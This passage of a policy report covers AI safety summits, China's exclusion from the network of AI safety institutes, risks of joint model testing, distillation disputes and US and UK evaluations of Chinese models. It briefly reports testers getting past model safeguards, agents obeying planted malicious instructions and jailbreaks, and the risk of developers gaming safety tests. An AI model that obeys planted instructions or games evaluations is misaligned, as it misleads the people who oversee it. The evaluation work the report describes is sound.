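| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Yes, vice-minister | Yes | Yes | Strong but general: possible "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, rank unclear | No, none of three texts | Yes, all three texts | Strongest: named capabilities and a plan for thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes, vice-premier | Yes | No | Weak: praise for earlier safety summits, no specific dangers |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes, rank unclear | Yes | Yes | None |

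This table could support an argument against inviting China, because the only text China did not sign is the strongest. The comparison between Bletchley and Seoul especially supports that argument, because nearly the same number of countries signed each text and most signed both. At Seoul, without China, ministers moved from general alarm to particular capabilities and outside evaluations.

That step has other explanations, though. Governments had six more months to work on the subject, and their scientific report on AI risks had come out in interim form. Sixteen companies had also just promised to set their own risk thresholds, as the UK government announced at the summit, so ministers were partly following the industry. Perhaps China would have blocked the passage on outside evaluations, but no draft or negotiator's account showing this has become public, and one would be needed to settle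 the matter.

The claim explains the decline after Seoul less well. China had accepted the words "catastrophic harm" in 2023, so it did not need a text as mild as the one in Paris, let alone New Delhi, in order to sign. Its position would have had to harden in between, and the available evidence of official Chinese opinion suggests the opposite. In 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for systems to oversee AI safety, in a passage about large-scale threats such as natural disasters. The same year, a quasi-governmental research academy compared AI to a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fears of an AI takeover as a reason for evaluating models. Elmgren and Guest, who report both statements, treat them as signs that some Chinese officials shared these worries, though the statements do not prove that China's diplomats would have asked for stronger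 wording.

The shift away from safety also began without China. In May 2024, the leaders of the G7, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union put innovation and inclusivity next to safety in the Seoul Declaration. The declaration also looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" in France, so the French had dropped "safety" from the title more than eight months before the Paris meeting. The 27 countries that wanted proposals on thresholds could have worked on them in the meantime without asking Beijing. The hosts and their close partners seem to have lost interest in safety on their own.

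The United States is less clearly to blame for the Paris summit's shift away from safety than it first appears. France had chosen its theme while Joe Biden was still president, and Donald Trump had been back in office for only three weeks when the summit opened. If Trump's officials had shaped the statement, they would presumably have signed it. Vance's speech drew attention to a shift that France had already made.

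American influence on the text is more plausible at New Delhi. A year after refusing a text about inclusive and sustainable AI, the United States endorsed one that relied on voluntary, industry-led measures and left out safety. A government with Vance's views would ask for roughly that. But India had its own reasons to move the talks from governance to the use of AI, and it would also have had to satisfy China, Russia and dozens of developing countries. The one-day delay may reflect hard bargaining at the end, but there is no public account of who wanted what.

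China's preferences probably helped shift the summits' emphasis toward development. It had asked for more attention to access and development since the first summit, and it had no reason to resist when France and India offered that. But its support doesn't show that it caused the change. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese visitors in Paris described the new emphasis as something they noticed, and several linked it to Europe's wish to compete in AI. They had an interest in blaming someone else, though their explanation fits the dates.

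The size of the summits may affect what their declarations say more than any one member does. The Bletchley Declaration had 29 parties, the Paris statement 63 and the New Delhi Declaration nearly 90. Each new government can object to a sentence it dislikes, and many of the newcomers cared more about access to AI than about the behaviour of frontier models. Removing China from the New Delhi list would have left 86 countries with much the same priorities.

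A subtler argument against China's presence is harder to dismiss. Britain and the United States may have stopped trying to do serious work at the summits because China was there, and put their effort into the Network, which did not include China. The summit texts would then have become weaker without China objecting to anything. The dates fit this explanation, since the Network first met in November 2024, after Seoul and before Paris. But a wish to work quickly with a few capable partners, as at Bletchley's testing session, would have produced the same result.

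Seoul is the most useful precedent for a host that wants both China's attendance and a strong statement. South Korea and Britain admitted China, and 27 other countries and the European Union agreed the ministers' statement without China. The drawback was that the statement's promise to promote outside evaluations covered models developed in the signatories' own countries, so it applied to American laboratories but not to Chinese ones.

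## The network of AI safety institutes, formed without China

The leaders who met in Seoul without China also agreed to link their countries' AI safety institutes. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, announced the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the summit, and it first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

### Ten members and no entry rule

In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders listed things their institutes might do together but did not set out how a country could join or who would decide. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the Network as a meeting of separate organisations and not yet an organisation of its own. It had no secretariat, so British and American officials did the organising.

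The list of members came out in September 2024, when Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the San Francisco meeting. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) lists the "initial members" as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each would send experts from its AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office".

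The organisers applied even that loose description broadly. Kenya had not signed the Seoul text, while Germany and Italy had signed it but were represented only through the EU. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted that Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would set up an institute. France had a new partnership between two research bodies but no official institute. The EU sent its AI Office, which is mainly a regulator. Several other members were still hiring, and the established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each.

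The Commerce Department gave no reason for adding Kenya beyond the members' shared wish to advance the science of AI safety. Kenya was the only African member, and the organisers may have wanted the Network to look less like a group of rich countries. Kenya's admission shows that they could choose to accept a country that had neither signed the founding text nor built an institute.

### Why China was not a member

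China had not signed the Seoul text, but that cannot have kept it out, because Kenya had not signed either.

China also had no national AI safety institute in 2024, which is a better explanation because the organisers would not have known whom to invite. Elmgren and Guest describe a contest inside China over who would run a national institute. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local institute, and the Beijing group called itself "Beijing-AISI" and hosted Britain's institute for a meeting in October 2024. Two senior computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, had publicly called for a national institute that July so that China could take part in the growing network. But Elmgren and Guest thought officials might not want to copy a British and American idea, and might fear the embarrassment of founding an institute to join the Network and then not being invited.

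Still, the organisers had admitted two countries without institutes, and China had offices that could plausibly have counted as "equivalent". One was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry that already ran its own AI evaluations. It would have fitted the American description at least as well as any Kenyan office.

The remaining possibility is that the organisers, above all the United States, did not want China in the Network. Elmgren and Guest report that China was not invited to San Francisco. The day after the Network's launch in Seoul, Raimondo told NPR (2024) that the aim was to work with "like-minded countries that believe in democracy, that oppose civil rights abuses". Asked how the effort could succeed without China, she said that the United States eventually wanted as many countries as possible to take part,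 was starting with like-minded ones and had "work to do with China". Her objection was to China's political system, so creating a Chinese institute would not have resolved it.

In a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting in November, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, stressed that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. That week the US institute, which chaired the Network, also announced a task force with the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, partly to stop adversaries from misusing American AI. That work would have made it awkward for the institute to chair a body with a Chinese state member.

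Shortly before the meeting, the Chinese scholars Li and Li (2024) offered a different account in *Can't leave China out of AI*. They argued that China had stayed away to distance itself from Western-centred efforts to write global rules, and that it preferred the United Nations as the main forum. They also insisted that China "must not be excluded" from setting the norms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it chose to stay away. Their article, an opinion piece in the state-owned China Daily, gives no evidence of what officials decided.

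Both governments may have been content with the result. Washington did not invite China, and there is no public sign that Beijing asked to join. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, concluded that the back story was unclear. Still, the American preference for like-minded members fits the evidence best, because it explains why Kenya was chosen over China. China's missing signature and lack of an institute do not explain that choice.

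### Chinese scientists in San Francisco

The United States did leave room for individual scientists from outside the network. In September 2024 Raimondo said that officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists", according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. She added that every country should agree to prevent the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, then listed "scientists from non-Network governments" among the attendees in its fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

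DigiChina reported that experts from Chinese institutions working on AI safety joined some of the San Francisco meetings, though it did not name them or describe what they heard. They had no vote and no right to be invited again, but their presence shows that the American hosts did not consider every session too sensitive for Chinese experts.

### What the Network has produced

The members began with a mission statement, which the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) sets out. They planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and inclusion. Under inclusion, they promised to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development" where appropriate, with no stated exception for China.

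They also agreed on six qualities a risk assessment should have, including that others can reproduce it and that it leads to action. These qualities are sensible, and any government would find them hard to oppose.

Research funding announced at the launch totaled more than $11 million, mostly for work on "synthetic content", meaning AI-generated images, audio and text that people can use for fraud or abuse.

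| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million, for AI safety work in partner countries, including on synthetic content |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | About $1.4 million a year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

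The headline figure includes only one year of the South Korean and Australian pledges. Including all four years of South Korea's pledge would bring the total to nearly $17 million, which is still a small sum. Each funder kept control of its own money.

The Network's first joint testing exercise was more novel. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The tests covered general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucination", in which a model invents details when it should rely only on a text it has been given. The main aim was to learn how institutes could test a model together and get reproducible results, more than to find out whether Llama was dangerous.

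The main finding was that small differences in method, or the techniques used to optimise a model, could change the results. Two competent institutes might therefore get different results from the same model because one had set it up differently. The members treated the exercise as a pilot and planned broader ones before the Paris summit in February 2025.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's "evolving priorities". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke mostly about building trust so that people would adopt AI. The new name fits the members' work, which had concentrated on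 how to test models. It also drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names. Britain became the Network Coordinator, which helps to shape the members' work on measurement.

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed in the San Diego discussions that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. The Kimi K3 tests, with the American models' safeguards off, measured the best the models could do. Members also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. They did not agree on how much information about a test to publish.

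In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, alongside another research conference, and completed its first best-practice document. The document is public and is meant for third-party evaluators, testers who do not work for the company that built the model. According to UK AISI, it covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, keeping proper logs, and fixing common faults.

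Some members published their own papers. Singapore's institute studied how to test a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it. This requires building realistic test conditions and judging how the system reaches a result as well as the result itself. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test will inform, then run cheap tests to see whether a more expensive one is worthwhile. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

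This work is useful but slow. The network took about 20 months from the San Francisco meeting to produce its first best-practice document, even though its ten members were mostly on friendly terms.

### Proposals for letting China in

Adan and colleagues published the most detailed plan just before the San Francisco meeting. They suggested three tiers of membership, with higher tiers getting more access and more say.

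| Tier | For whom | What members could do | Possible Chinese place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an institute or equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, use everything the Network shares | None proposed |
| Associate | Countries with newer safety work, or ones that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups and use some shared resources, without a vote | The Chinese government |
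| Observer | Research bodies, companies and other outsiders with relevant expertise | Join particular working groups and give advice | Chosen institutes or scientists |

Associate status would let members work with the Chinese government on shared interests without taking up subjects on which they disagree, such as human rights. Adan and colleagues compared this to Britain's approach at Bletchley Park. Observer status would avoid dealing with the Chinese government as a whole. Adan and colleagues' candidates for observer status included Yao and Zhang, as well as a policy institute at Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory had built a widely used evaluation platform and a test covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

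They also proposed working groups that would each complete one project, such as writing an evaluation or collecting good practice on one risk, and then close. A Chinese institute could take part. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, and members would know more when they chose partners for the next one. This is the most practical of the proposals because it needs no decision about China's status and builds on the Americans having already let some Chinese experts attend.

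Full membership has had less support. Adan and colleagues did not suggest it for China, even though having a national institute would seem to qualify a country for the core tier. Li and Li wanted China to help write the rules, but in a broader forum.

Adan and colleagues took the objections seriously. An institute might not want to reveal a model's design or the best ways to draw out its abilities, since a rival could use both to build stronger systems. Companies might also stop giving institutes early access to their models if they thought the results would be passed on. Related worries are part of the wider security case against testing models with Chinese state bodies.

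These objections apply much more to the core tier than to a single working group. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models or companies' sensitive data through the Network, even among its closest members, and thought national security tests might be best kept among governments that already share intelligence. If members followed that advice, an observer on a project to translate test questions, for example, would have no access to such secrets.

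CSIS warned more generally that each new member can slow a small group and dilute its expertise. It suggested admitting only countries that could show they had something to contribute. China would pass that test more easily than Kenya or Australia would have in 2024, so the test does not support excluding China. In the same paper, CSIS argued that the Network was a chance to extend American leadership in AI governance, which a Chinese member would complicate.

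It is less clear that Beijing would accept a lower tier. Adan and colleagues warned that some countries might resent the status they received. If Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of not being invited, they could find it just as embarrassing to attend without a vote when Kenya had one. Giving observer status to a university or a single scientist avoids much of this problem, because the Chinese state would not have to accept any status itself.

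Another difficulty is deciding who would speak for China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the Chinese nor the American government has one body that combines the skill to test models with national security authority and access to top leaders. A Chinese institute could therefore help write a good test but could not promise that anyone in Beijing would act on the result. Most of the Network's members have the same limitation, so it is a reason to expect less from Chinese membership but not to refuse it.

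### Since China formed its own counterpart

When CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, its website described it as representing China in work with similar institutes abroad. DigiChina thought this might allow China to join the network, but expected opposition to continue because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that heightened the sense of competition.

China has not yet joined the Network, which listed the same ten members in December 2025 and July 2026. This is further evidence that China's lack of an institute was not the main reason it was left out, although CnAISDA's unclear link to the government gives members a reason to hesitate.

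Other countries besides China also remain outside the Network. The U.S. Department of Commerce once described it as having ten members "with more underway", but no new members have joined since. India has its own institute and has hosted a summit, but is not a member. The members may simply prefer a small group, in which case inviting China would also raise the question of why India and others had to wait.

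### Did the work depend on keeping China out?

Most of what the Network has published would have been no riskier to produce if a Chinese institute had taken part. The first joint test covered subjects such as academic knowledge and used a model that anyone could already download. The Network's mission statement, its description of a good risk assessment and its best-practice guidance are all public, so Chinese evaluators can already use the guidance.

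The institutes have done their more sensitive work outside the Network. In the week of the San Francisco meeting, the American and British institutes released early findings from their joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its biological and hacking abilities and found that they could routinely get around its safeguards. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together as well. Joining the Network would not have given China a place in these tests.

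China's absence probably mattered more for keeping the United States in the Network. In October 2024 AI companies were still asking Congress to give the US institute a basis in law, and Donald Trump won the presidential election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting. If the US institute had shared the Network with a Chinese government body, it would have been easy to attack politically. Without the United States, the Network would have lost its closest link to the companies that build the leading models. This is a guess about politics, but it is the best argument that the Network needed to start without China. It applies less strongly to individual Chinese scientists, whose presence in San Francisco seems to have caused no trouble.

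Members may also privately share information that they would withhold if China belonged. Their mission statement allows them to exchange results from their national tests "as appropriate", but outsiders cannot see how often they do. If those exchanges are frequent and detailed, the Network has gained more from its narrow membership than its publications show.

The drawback of leaving China out is easier to see in disputes over test results. The pilot showed that small choices of method can change a model's score, and in 2026 DeepSeek and the American institute gave very different accounts of how close DeepSeek V4 Pro came to the leading American models. An agreed method would help show how much of a gap in scores comes from the models and how much from the tests. The Network is writing one without the help of any Chinese institute, so Chinese developers have less reason to accept bad results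 from it.

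## Security objections to testing models with Chinese state bodies

Joint testing of AI models requires each side to reveal things that companies and governments usually keep to themselves. Writing a common testing method, as the Network has done, reveals very little. The case against joint testing with Chinese state bodies depends on what would be revealed and who would see it.

### What each side would have to show

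Suppose an American and a Chinese institute agreed to test each other's best models for hacking ability. They would need access to the models, a set of tasks, techniques for getting each model to do its best, and a way of sharing the results.

A Chinese partner can simply download an open-weight model. Customers use closed models through the developer's service with safeguards on, but testers may need them off, as they were for the American models in the Kimi K3 tests. A Chinese state tester given an American model without safeguards could use it for real attacks, or save its answers to train a Chinese model. Tests can involve a lot of text. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated attack in which each model gets up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each of ten runs, or up to a billion in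 total, though much of that is probably the model rereading its own earlier work.

The tasks are sensitive too. Writing good test questions about biological weapons requires knowing which steps defeat amateurs, so the questions reveal those steps to anyone who reads them. A developer trying to build a dangerous capability could also use a demanding test to measure its progress. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would hand to a rival. A developer that had seen the questions could also cheat by training its model to refuse those and little else, which would make the model look safer than it is.

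Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, is probably the hardest part of testing to share safely, because a technique that improves the test can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models. A tester who shared an equally effective technique for hacking would improve the partner's models at hacking, even if the partner copied no files, and the disclosure could not be undone.

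If joint testing finds a way past an American model's safeguards, the Chinese partner can use it against the public version until the developer fixes the problem. The sharing may also be unequal. CAICT, the think tank inside China's industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests of Chinese models have identified high risks, but it has anonymised most of the published results. A foreign partner that received results in that form would not know which developers' models posed the risks, but Beijing could still advertise that its models had gone through international testing.

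Security objections to testing models with Chinese state bodies are strongest when the tests measure an unreleased model's weapons-related capabilities, and weakest when the model is public, the subject is harmless and the partners plan to publish everything.

### The Chinese institutes' ties to the state

Any Chinese body that could run such a test with government backing would have close ties to the state. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of public sources by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers Chinese organisations doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes. Its most promising candidates were CAICT; TC260, a committee of the national standards body; a policy institute at Tsinghua University; and two government-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

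Other Chinese bodies have closer links to the defence industry. CCID, a research centre, belongs to the same ministry as CAICT, and that ministry also supervises the agency that manages China's defence industry. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, works closely with Harbin Institute of Technology, a university known for military research. Chinese law also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a laboratory might be unable to keep a promise of secrecy.

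Test material could reach the army or the security services through these ties, but the ties are not evidence that any has. A Chinese official could raise the same objection to the American institute, which has a task force with military and intelligence agencies.

The ties also make these bodies useful. IAPS thinks CAICT probably has a lot of influence over Chinese developers through an industry alliance it helps lead. An academic without such ties would be a safer partner, but would be less likely to persuade a company to change its model.

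Another objection is that Chinese institutes run some tests that Western governments would not want to help improve. CAICT's platform checks models for gender bias and violent content, but also for "public order and morality", and a TC260 standard includes tests of whether a model's output complies with political controls. A Western institute that helped to improve these methods might be aiding censorship. There is some common ground, since TC260's voluntary risk framework covers biological weapons and the loss of human control. But TC260 seems less committed to these subjects in its firmer rules. An early draft of its testing standard mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception, but the first draft of the national standard based on it did not.

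### The dispute over copied models

In 2026, American officials accused Chinese companies of having already taken much of what a joint test might expose. The dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, which is common and generally legal. According to The Express Tribune (2026), American officials distinguish it from extraction on a scale they regard as intellectual property theft.

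Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made the accusation on the government's behalf on 23 April. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, early in the year. On 24 April a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the claims "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

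The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cyber security agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described systems for spreading millions of requests across accounts and platforms.

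China's commerce ministry answered both times. In its July reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, pointed to how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, and said that many American companies distil Chinese models. In its September reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly. The ministry offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design.

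The ministry's claim that everyone distils does not address the American complaint, which is about companies collecting outputs in bulk without permission. But OpenAI and Anthropic have their own interests, since they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot easily check figures such as Anthropic's count of nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges.

The best outside evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and government and company documents, published by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found that Chinese researchers and companies commonly use American models to produce training material, and that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The review confirms that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't show that any of the six companies broke the rules.

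Reuters also reported that Z.AI had missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. If this is true, Z.AI was relying to some degree on the outputs of American models.

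At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting against theft, according to an American official. They made no firm commitment. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and some operators already serving them need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

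Keeping Chinese institutes out of safety tests would not have stopped the copying that American agencies describe, because distillers can work through ordinary accounts. But joint testing could still be unsafe, because testers can have better access than customers. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort, partly linked to people associated with Moonshot, to extract its models' protected reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers. A joint test that showed this reasoning to a state partner would provide the same material without the partner having to extract it.

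The political effect is easier to predict, because an official in Washington would struggle to defend giving a Chinese ministry access to a model that Chinese companies have been accused of copying. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

### Which topics carry less risk

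People who favour cooperation reply that AI safety covers many subjects, and that cooperation on some reveals far less than on others. Bucknall and colleagues developed this argument by examining four areas of technical work in which governments had begun to cooperate or prominent people had urged them to. For each, they asked whether working with a rival could advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They based their judgements on reasoning and historical comparison, not experiments.

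| Area | Example | Judgement | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Less challenging | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or a partner could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Less challenging | Governments could push rules that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for research | More challenging | A partner could tamper with it or use it to build harmful systems |
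| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability | More challenging | Partners could pass on elicitation techniques or weapons knowledge |

Verification raises fewer security objections because checking a claim can reveal less than investigating a system. If a developer has already declared how much computing power it used, an inspector needs only enough information to confirm the number. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of an agreed resolution. However, many methods for verifying claims about AI are still immature, so governments that chose this topic would mostly be doing research together and could not yet rely on inspections. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws, to make backdoors harder to hide.

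There is also a precedent for sharing a safety device. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from the lower risk of accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety technique would also have to be explainable without revealing sensitive technology, but some techniques make models more useful as well as safer.

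Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments to avoid the two harder areas. Within evaluations, they see less danger in testing models for false or biased content, and particular value in comparing results across languages. Partners could also study why scores are unreliable, which requires no work on weapons. Early experiments suggest that secure testing environments could keep the test data private, which would partly ease the worry about handing over test questions.

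The paper compares the risks of cooperation but does not measure the benefits, and its lists of risks and topics are not meant to be complete. None of its 22 authors gave a Chinese affiliation, so it is a weak guide to what Beijing would be afraid to reveal. It dates from April 2025, before the American government's accusations about distillation. Those accusations would probably not change its ranking, since writing a common definition of an incident gives nobody a model to copy. But officials who distrust China may now demand more before they agree even to the easier topics.

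The paper's most important omission is the benefits of joint testing. The safest topics may be the least useful to test, and a shared test of whether models help with biological weapons could prevent more harm than a shared test for bias. A government could reasonably accept a larger risk for a larger gain, but the paper does not help it decide how much risk to accept.

Safety institutes also withhold sensitive details from their allies, at least in what they publish. Canada's institute calls this "selective disclosure", and UK AISI says it does so because other people might misuse the material and because models might learn the answers, which would spoil the test. CAISI likewise described its biology questions in a couple of sentences and reported only how often models complied and how detailed their answers were. Close allies may receive more in private, but a Chinese partner could receive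 the method and overall scores without the questions, much as many friendly governments do.

### Testing Chinese models without China

The American and British institutes have avoided most of these problems by testing Chinese models themselves. Anyone could download the models they tested in 2026, except Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public.

| Published | Tester | Model | Design | Main finding |
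|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | Three DeepSeek models | 19 benchmarks, against four American models | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks, and censorship questions in four languages | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but highly censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two held out from developers | About eight months behind |
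| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Capability, security and safeguard tests | Similar to an American model released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | Four to seven months behind on hacking |
| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | 41 tasks in writing attack code and one simulated network | Well behind the leading American models |

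In its first DeepSeek evaluation, which covered security as well as ability, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

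To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, and assumed that the chance of a correct answer was 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty therefore has an even chance of answering it correctly. The American model closest in ability was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, and a different mix of tests would have produced a different lag. DeepSeek was close to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newer model, on a public science benchmark (90 per cent against 96), but far behind it on CAISI's private software test (44 against 78). CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it picked ones that favoured American models.

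UK AISI's hacking tests ranged from beginner to expert level, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes reported opposite trends in the broader gap, but UK AISI's estimate covers only hacking, which may explain much of the difference. UK AISI also calculated that one simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model.

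GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results in tests. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved writing attack code. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but no publicly known attack hijacked it. Because people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, these tests show only the minimum that a determined person could get it to do.

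Chinese developers publish higher scores for their models. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. On 27 July, four days after the British and American institutes published low scores for Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry said some Chinese models already had world-leading capabilities. In its July and September statements, the ministry accused Washington of politicising technology but did not mention the institutes' tests. The complaint has some merit for the first DeepSeek evaluation, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". It is harder to apply to the British tests, which found the gap narrowing.

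Even a fair test of a downloaded model cannot show what data a company used, whether it distilled an American model, which dangers it found before release, or what it is building next. The results also may not apply to the developer's own online service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.AI's service might behave differently, especially in security tests. UK AISI could not tell whether models stopped partway through an attack because they lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it had made no special effort to draw out their full ability. The developers might have been able to help with both problems.

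The institutes also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to release its weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability therefore rests on a single benchmark and is less certain than their estimates for other models. This problem could become more common. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI) whether to let foreigners download their models. If Beijing stopped the downloads, foreign institutes would have to test models through the companies' own services or ask for cooperation they can now do without.

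## The China AI Safety and Development Association

American and British evaluators can test any Chinese model they can download without Chinese help. For anything more, such as a common testing method or a developer's cooperation, they need a contact in China, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) exists largely to be one. Eight Chinese universities, laboratories and government think tanks launched it in February 2025. Its founders described it as China's version of an AI safety institute, though it works quite differently from the British and American ones.

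### Concern before Bletchley Park

Some Chinese AI experts were worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s, according to Singer and colleagues, whose history of the association draws on dozens of interviews. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms, which included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who also advises China's cabinet, the State Council, chaired the body.

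Chinese regulators issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Their main concern was what people could see and publish online. The 2023 rules required safety assessments, but mostly to stop models producing politically sensitive text.

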